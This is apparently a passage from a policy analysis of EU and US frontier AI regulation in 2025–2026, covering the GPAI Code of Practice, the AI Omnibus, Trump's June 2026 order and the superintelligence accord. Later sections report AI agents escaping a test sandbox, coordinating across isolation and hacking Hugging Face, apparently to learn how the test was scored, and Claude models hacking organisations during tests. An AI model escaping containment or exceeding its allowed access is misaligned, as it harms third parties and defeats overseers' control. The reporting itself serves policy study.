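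Eight measures ranked near the top on both counts. For each measure, the percentages are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four kinds of risk, who agreed it would be effective.

| Measure | Agreement | In the final Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Yes, but near misses have no deadline |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | Yes |
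| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Outside review of how companies test | 63–83% | Not as a separate duty |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Only as an example of good practice |
| Governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% | Yes, as a recognised way to meet a broader duty |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Only as an example of a safeguard |
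| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% | No, developers set their own |

Four of the eight are therefore substantially in the Code. Whistleblower protection was weakened the most, because it had its own commitment in the second draft but not in the final Code. EU law already protects whistleblowers to some extent, but the experts who wrote the chapter considered that protection too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

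The survey shows that the Code matches what many experts wanted, but it is weak evidence that they caused the match. The survey came out on 14 November 2024, the same day as the Code's first draft, which already included outside testing. The survey and the Code also shared people and ideas. Risto Uuk, one of the survey's authors, was at the Future of Life Institute, which had long advocated outside assessment. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright. Uuk and colleagues say that the survey began before Bommasani's appointment and was unrelated to it.

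Their sample may also have favoured strict measures. Only a quarter of the 303 people they approached took part, and people from industry made up 17% of those approached but 8% of respondents. They also asked participants to assume that the law would require companies to adopt each measure, that companies would implement it properly, and that a capable regulator would supervise them. None of this was certain for the Code, which was voluntary and depended on an AI Office that was still hiring.

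### Pressure from outside

Opponents of the Code also lobbied outside the workshops. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on key parts of the Act, among them the duties on GPAI. The delay to the Code helped their argument. It was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. The Commission refused to pause any part of the Act.

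In March, Brando Benifei and several other MEPs who had negotiated the Act warned the Commission that the third draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They considered it undemocratic for a code to narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process the same month, complaining that the text did too little to protect access to reliable information. Digital rights groups also objected that catastrophic risks were gaining priority over rights.

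The change had a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model can discriminate without them. But the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The experts could have defended either list, so putting catastrophic risks first was partly a choice, and an unsurprising one given who they were.

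The final text partly addressed these critics' concerns. It lists fundamental rights among the five types of risk that developers must consider, alongside public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. But it did not restore discrimination to the named risks. Companies wanted less regulation in general, yet the topics that remained were mostly those that frontier-risk experts cared about most, which makes it harder to see the result as simply a victory for industry.

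The companies may still have had an effect. The third draft dropped the performance indicators in March, before the American letter and the July appeal, so neither can explain that change. The workshops might explain it, since developers had months to argue that detailed indicators were unworkable, and the third draft's stated aim was to streamline and simplify the Code.

### Who would have to comply

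The nine authors called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but published a list of concerns with it. They had written the chapter for five to 15 developers, and the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover far more, since by some estimates hundreds of models would meet it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier to contest a classification, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

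This makes the number of regulated models harder to use as a sign of the experts' influence. If the Commission raised the threshold, fewer developers would face the duties, but nine experts, including Bengio, had suggested changing it in July 2025 to achieve that. Whether such a change weakened the regime would depend on whether the regime still covered the most capable models.

The authors also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They cited Britain's institute as a model because it paid well, recruited quickly and sent people to California to find staff. They had worked with the AI Office for nine months and found its staff excellent but busy with urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. These concerns were early warnings of policy drift.

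On 18 July the Commission published guidelines that partly settled who was covered. They set the figure of 10^23 operations for GPAI models in general and left the systemic-risk threshold unchanged. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, which very few companies could afford. Most firms that adapt an existing model therefore did not take on the systemic-risk duties.

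### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance by other means.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups that Bareis blamed for the revolt against binding rules in 2023, also signed. In April 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 28 names. By September, eight of these were no longer listed, none of them leading developers, and one new name had appeared. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither list.

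Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. It was particularly concerned about copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which frontier-risk experts had written. It said it supported AI safety but considered the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

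Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code did go beyond the Act on external evaluation, which the Act does not require before release. But that was also a reason to make the Code voluntary, and Meta is still bound by the Act itself.

Signing the Code may not have changed much for companies that already tested their models for dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the chapter would make developers' practices safer. But Uuk and colleagues had deliberately chosen measures that some companies already used, and several of the most popular were included in the Code. The Code's effect is likely to be largest where a company would otherwise have dropped a test or skipped outside evaluation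 to release a model sooner.

The indicator for what the rules demand has changed from no to a conditional yes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have promised to let independent evaluators test their most capable new models before release, if the companies can find qualified ones. Meta has made no such promise under the Code, and the Act does not require it to.

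## November 2025 to July 2026: the EU reopens the AI Act

In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause any part of the AI Act, but on 19 November, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force, it proposed to delay the largest part. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus because it was part of a package of changes to several digital laws. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

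### Why the Commission reopened the law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two official reasons: technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those systems. Without standards, a company selling software that screens job applicants would have had to meet the Act's requirements with no agreed way of showing that it did. The problem was real enough that by early November 2025 Europe's standards bodies had announced exceptional measures to speed up their work, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

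Late standards justify only a delay. Political pressure helps explain why the Commission also wanted lighter duties. In July 2025, more than 40 company heads had asked for a two-year pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* reported that Germany's new digital ministry was talking to Brussels that summer about avoiding overregulation.

Critics had fewer opportunities to influence the proposal. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum, the only formal channel for civil society to take part in carrying out the law. Applications closed in September 2025, but seven months later the AI Office still had not set up the forum. In a joint appeal summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, 35 organisations and researchers complained that scrutiny of the Omnibus had been confined to "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mainly from industry.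 This was a setback for outside groups in general, but it matters less for frontier-risk experts, whose formal channel is the Scientific Panel.

### From a failed trilogue to a deal

On 26 March 2026, MEPs voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that supported a delay and asked for fixed new dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

The talks with governments nevertheless broke down that spring, over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), backed by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted makers of these products to follow their own sector's safety law instead of the AI Act. Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Several governments and the centre-left refused, including Merz's coalition partner, the Social Democrats. The day before the talks, the Social Democrats' group in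 the German parliament wrote to its European colleagues under the heading "VERY URGENT!", warning of gaps in protection and arguing that the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones. The Future of Life Institute's account of the dispute summarises reporting by Politico and Euractiv, though the institute itself has campaigned for the Act.

Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started in August, so those who wanted a delay could not keep negotiating for long. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026) reports that the deal removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but kept medical devices in it. Medical device makers may still get part of what the EPP wanted, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit where other product laws already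 give equal protection.

### What legislators changed

| | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | From August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | From August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From August to 2 December 2026 |
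| Removed | Direct application of most of the Act to machinery | The Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law |
| Removed | Duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI | Companies must only take measures to support staff training |
| Removed | The Commission's power to approve codes of practice through secondary legislation | It publishes an assessment of each code |
| Added | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
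| Added | Sole supervision by the AI Office of many products built on GPAI models | With powers to inspect and fine |
| Added | Duty to give the AI Office adequate resources | Subject to the EU budget |
| Left alone | Duties on GPAI developers, including the systemic-risk duties | In force since August 2025 |
| Left alone | Powers to investigate and fine GPAI developers | Began on 2 August 2026, as planned |

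Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the demands on high-risk systems but left them largely intact. But the delay can benefit companies even after the duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of the same model. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

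Legislators also tightened parts of the proposal. The Commission had wanted to give companies until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content (King & Spalding, *AI Round-up*, 2025), but the final text sets the deadline two months earlier. The mix of postponed duties, trimmed requirements and a new ban is close to what one would have predicted from Gravey and Jordan's study of environmental law.

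### The rules for GPAI models

Legislators did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define the systemic-risk class and set out developers' duties. They also did not change Articles 88 to 94 on supervision or Article 101 on fines. The timetable in Article 113 changed for high-risk systems but not for GPAI, and developers of older models still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can still change the computation threshold.

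The only change to the GPAI chapter removes the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code of practice through secondary legislation and give it general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council considered this power unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a developer complies with the law. Little changes in practice, since developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission can still write common rules itself if a code proves inadequate.

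Article 75 changed much more. It covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

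For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make it cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day.

But legislators did not extend these powers to the supervision of models. If the AI Office suspects that a developer has neglected a systemic risk, it still has to use its older powers to demand documents and evaluate the model, and these do not allow it to search the developer's offices. Officials may use what they learn from inspecting a chatbot for any purpose under the Act, so an inspection might help a case about the underlying model, though nobody has tested this in court.

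Legislators also missed a chance to strengthen the Scientific Panel. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. It still has no such deadline for responding to an alert from the Panel about a dangerous model.

The new work could also make drift more likely. The promise of "adequate resources" specifies no amount and is subject to the budget. If the AI Office doesn't hire enough people, supervising chatbots and platforms will take staff away from frontier models, even though the duties on those models haven't changed.

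### Why the systemic-risk regime was spared

The simplest explanation is that the official case for delay didn't apply to GPAI. High-risk systems lacked standards and enough national supervisors, but GPAI developers already had a single supervisor and a finished Code, which most of the leading developers had signed. A government that wanted to postpone the systemic-risk duties would have needed a different argument, probably that the duties were too strict.

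Such a government would also have had less to gain. The systemic-risk duties apply to only a few developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe. Merz was fighting for German industry, which mostly uses frontier models rather than building them. National interest can also lead governments to oppose the systemic-risk duties, as the 2023 revolt over foundation models showed, but by 2026 Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both signed the Code and had less need of government protection.

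Alarm over new models probably helped protect the GPAI rules, but it came late. Around the time the talks collapsed, a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had decided not to release for fear it could exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also briefed the Commission on the model's hacking abilities. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, argued that the Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for overseeing such a model, whereas Britain relied on developers' goodwill. Weakening those powers in the same weeks would have been awkward. But MEPs had adopted their position in March, before the hearing, so the alarm can at most explain why nobody added cuts to the GPAI rules at the end.

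Legal entrenchment is harder to credit with the survival of the systemic-risk regime. It did not stop the EU from amending the Act, and there is no sign that a blocking minority had to defeat an attempt to repeal the regime. The dispute that broke up the talks was about industrial products. Entrenchment may instead have discouraged opponents from attempting repeal. With the August deadline approaching, a second dispute, over GPAI, could have made them lose the delay they wanted most. In the United States, Trump could revoke Biden's order without risking anything else he wanted.

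### Did the regime pass a test?

On the more hopeful reading, the EU had a real chance to cut the systemic-risk regime and chose not to. The law was open for amendment, a huge majority favoured simplification, and European companies had asked for a pause that included GPAI. The American government had also objected to the Code. Even so, neither the wording of the systemic-risk duties nor the date for enforcement changed.

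A more pessimistic reading is that the reopening proved the EU would cut its new AI law. Legislators quickly postponed duties that had not yet taken effect. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that the wider deregulation drive was too slow, which suggests that companies will ask for more cuts. The reasons for sparing the GPAI rules could also weaken. If hundreds of models pass the computation threshold, as the Code's drafters feared, more of them will be European, and more governments will have a domestic company to protect.

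The hopeful reading is accurate about what happened, but it is fairly weak evidence about the future because nobody attacked the regime directly. The gloomier reading leaves out that the high-risk duties were easy to postpone because they hadn't started. GPAI duties already apply to new models, so legislators would have to suspend rules that companies are following. They could more easily extend the August 2027 deadline for older models, but this would make little difference to the most capable models because developers replace them so quickly.

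### Proposals since July 2026

Some later proposals would make the law stricter. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that several MEPs wanted to add liability rules, which would determine who pays when AI causes harm. Axel Voss, who had thought in 2023 that Parliament's first plans for general-purpose AI went too far, complained that the Commission had neglected liability and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

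A gap in the Act might also justify reopening the GPAI rules. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, called this a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). But later that month, she and her commissioners had still not decided whether to propose more regulation, partly because of the cost if other countries didn't follow.

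Other plans could lead to cuts. The Commission intends to propose another digital package in the second quarter of 2027, covering simplification and copyright, according to techUK's *What the European Commission 2027 Work Programme means for UK tech*. It isn't clear whether the package will amend the AI Act, though new copyright rules could affect the copyright duties of all GPAI developers. According to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), a blueprint for industrial AI that von der Leyen received on 30 November lists four conditions for success, including simpler regulation and certification of AI models. Certification could mean more checks.

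Frontier-risk groups have mostly asked the EU to use its existing law. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA, joined by Stuart Russell and two MEPs, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their own models. EU leaders had already heard from Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Mistral at their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

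## 2026: frontier risk returns to US policy by executive action

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before such tools became widely available. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Such a model can help software companies repair these flaws, but it can also help criminals or hostile governments exploit them before the repairs are ready. Fifteen months after Trump ended developers' duty to report on their most powerful models, his officials began to discuss examining new models before release.

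### The order Trump would not sign

The administration was on poor terms with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts. In April the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Washington Post reported that his Anthropic ties worried White House officials.

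Government testing expanded anyway. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five. The Commerce Department said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

Some officials wanted more than voluntary agreements, and an early draft of a new executive order would have made government vetting mandatory. The version that reached Trump on 21 May made vetting voluntary, but he refused to sign it because he thought it might slow innovation. He signed a very similar order on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the two, which was that the period of early government access had fallen from 90 days to 30.

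### What the June order does

The main part of Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary procedure.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
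2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October. It could give the model to the government on 1 September, and officials might find that the model can break into software many hospitals use. They could then suggest including the software's maker among the first partners. But the developer can decline to take part, and the order doesn't say what happens if officials consider a model too dangerous to release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a licence or permit for new models.

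Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting government systems, and it required the Treasury to set up a clearing house where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The definition of a covered model depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, thought it notable that the final decision went to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on where officials set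 the threshold.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to design the procedure. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the procedure contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

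More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished, and a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Stan noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for a review whose terms their smaller competitors had not seen.

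At least one company appears to have used the procedure. In early September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review and that the process had been "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review changed anything about the release.

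### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, while officials were designing the framework, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

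The incident made loss of control much harder to dismiss as speculation. Lutnick had left it off CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks" in 2025, but there was now a documented case with a real company as the victim.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework arrived only weeks after the breaches. But the June order had already set the framework's deadline, so the breaches can't explain why officials produced it. The clearest direct response to the breaches came from Congress, where Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September.

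An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It relies on existing law, so it doesn't depend on the June order.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists four commitments in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026): controls to monitor what models can do, internal teams to run the controls, cooperation with independent auditors,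 and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The companies had no dates for this until they met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form the teams, hire auditors and announce how they will ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held the first committee meetings by then.

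The wording on unexpected access closely fits the Hugging Face incident, and it brings loss of control back into US policy, at least as a promise. But each company chooses its own auditor. The White House's account of the meeting includes no requirement that the auditor examine a model before release, or that the company delay a release if the auditor objects. The EU Code of Practice is far more specific about who may evaluate a model and how much time and access they need.

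On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. (On the day of the accord, Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, which means early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the FTC. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

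These reports name only government officials as members. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That list does not include AI researchers outside the companies, though some might take part through public interest groups.

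A few days before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that other countries would continue. He also thought existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with AI harms. Under its charter, the group is to address threats without overregulating, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

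At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk, much the same ones that frontier-risk experts could have listed. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from a conservative news site, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

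### A small testing centre moves closer to the White House

Meanwhile, CAISI was losing people and independence. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director, because Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

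In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would leave the centre to work at the White House under Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the centre to report to it informally.

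Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the companies, while others expect that being closer to Trump will bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen. Outside experts have already lost the ability to check how the government tests models and what it finds, because publication has ended.

### Congress and the November elections

By May, Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing, although some members had drafted bills to do so. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*, in The American Conservative, reported an early count that gave them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 228 of the 435 House seats.

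Two groups with money from the AI industry had taken opposite sides on regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million and saw 10 of its 17 candidates win. The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and receives money from donors including the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

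These totals are a poor measure of what voters thought about AI. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and both groups mostly stayed out of the general election after fighting in the primaries. The AI groups' largest general election bet was on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

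Voters had grown uneasy about AI, and two-thirds told NBC's exit poll that it would do society more harm than good. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres, which is often about local power supplies and has little to do with losing control of a model. Exit polls also found that the economy was the top issue for most voters.

The new majority will find it easier to investigate than to legislate. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, warned technology executives to expect many subpoenas from him and his colleagues. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto bills. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Based on the early count, Democrats would need the votes of at least 13 Republicans in the Senate and 62 in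 the House.

### Who caused the return?

The June order was probably a response to Mythos. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of the model, officials were considering a mandatory review, and press reports named Mythos as the catalyst. The Hugging Face incident came too late to explain the order but fits the terms of the accord. Both were the kind of shock that Haas says leaves officials uncertain and ready to listen to specialists.

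But the specialists who gained most were in the security agencies. The order gave the key decision to the NSA, and in April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run CAISI. Security officials also had their own reasons to act. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI had risen 89% in a year. Google had also found the first known case of hackers using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw. These officials did not get everything they wanted, since the mandatory review was dropped and the 90 days were cut to 30.

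Company leaders had access to officials throughout. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order while drafting it, and six chief executives or their deputies attended the signing of the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). This access probably helps explain why the measures all stayed voluntary. OpenAI, at least, did want the government to do something, since it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

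Anthropic was suing the government over the Pentagon's designation, so it presumably had little goodwill with officials. Its influence came instead from what it disclosed about Mythos and its decision to restrict access. If it had released the model quietly, officials might have learned of the danger only after an attack.

The evidence of influence is weakest for outside experts. None of the accounts of the order credits them with drafting it, whereas Politico credited RAND with drafting the 2023 order. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was a typical frontier-risk request, but it came from insiders, and two months later Clayton rejected even a pause.

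The experts' earlier work still mattered. CAISI exists because the Biden administration took their concerns seriously in 2023, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new reviews to draw on the centre's expertise. When Mythos appeared, the government already had testing agreements and people who could run the tests. But officials can use the experts' old proposals without consulting the experts again.

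### The two orders compared

| | Biden's order of October 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Published computation thresholds, with a definition based on dangerous abilities | Classified threshold, based on cyber abilities |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Developers' part | Must report training plans, security and test results | May give the government early access to the model |
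| Legal force | Defense Production Act, with penalties | None for developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and no licensing |
| Main agencies | Commerce, including NIST | NSA, Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with Commerce consulted |
| Openness | Draft reporting rule open to public comment | Framework unpublished, tests classified |
| Outside views | Academics, civil society and unions, where feasible | Developers help to design the framework |

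Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in most respects, but it lets officials examine the model itself, whereas Biden's let them read a developer's account of its own tests. Direct examination is closer to the outside assessment that frontier-risk experts have wanted since 2022. A developer that expects bad results can decline to take part, but Biden's order would have required it to report the results of any tests it had run.

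Congress voted on neither order, so a later president could revoke Trump's as Trump revoked Biden's. Trump's order may be less likely to be revoked because it is narrow and costs companies little. It also leaves out civil rights, whose inclusion alongside model testing helped make Biden's order a target. A Democratic successor would probably want to add requirements to Trump's order.

The programme is more likely to lapse than to be revoked. Officials could stop running tests, or companies could stop submitting models, and outsiders might not notice because the framework and results are secret. But Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry takes part. If every other leading developer submits its models, one that refuses may look careless to customers and courts, even after a president has cancelled the order.

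### Did US influence collapse after all?

Binding federal rules collapsed, and nothing in 2026 restored them. Developers can still legally release a frontier model without first telling the government anything about it. But the government's interest in frontier risk never quite disappeared, and by June 2026 it was stronger than at any time since Trump took office.

The experts have not clearly regained their influence. Their main topics, including loss of control, are back on the agenda, but intelligence officials, White House staff and company executives are making the decisions. US attention to frontier risk does not seem to have declined steadily, since two alarming events were enough to change the policy of an administration that had mocked AI safety in Paris. Because alarm prompted the change, the policy depends on how long the alarm lasts. The task force's report will be an early test,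 since the task force can either recommend binding duties on "model control" or leave the subject to the companies' auditors.

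## August to December 2026: the EU begins to enforce

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine GPAI developers, a year after the Act's duties began to apply to them. It already had recent incidents to investigate. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks earlier, and on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

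### Staff, money and somewhere to test

A few days before the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the responsible unit at 36. A year earlier, those who wrote the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Reaching that from 36 would mean adding nearly 30 people a year, but Pour Demain may be counting more than one unit, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller.

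The safety chapter's drafters expected it to apply to between five and 15 developers, which would give each developer two to seven of the 36 officials. That might be enough for routine supervision but not for investigating an incident as large as the July break-in. The AI Omnibus also put many chatbots and large platforms under the AI Office's supervision that summer.

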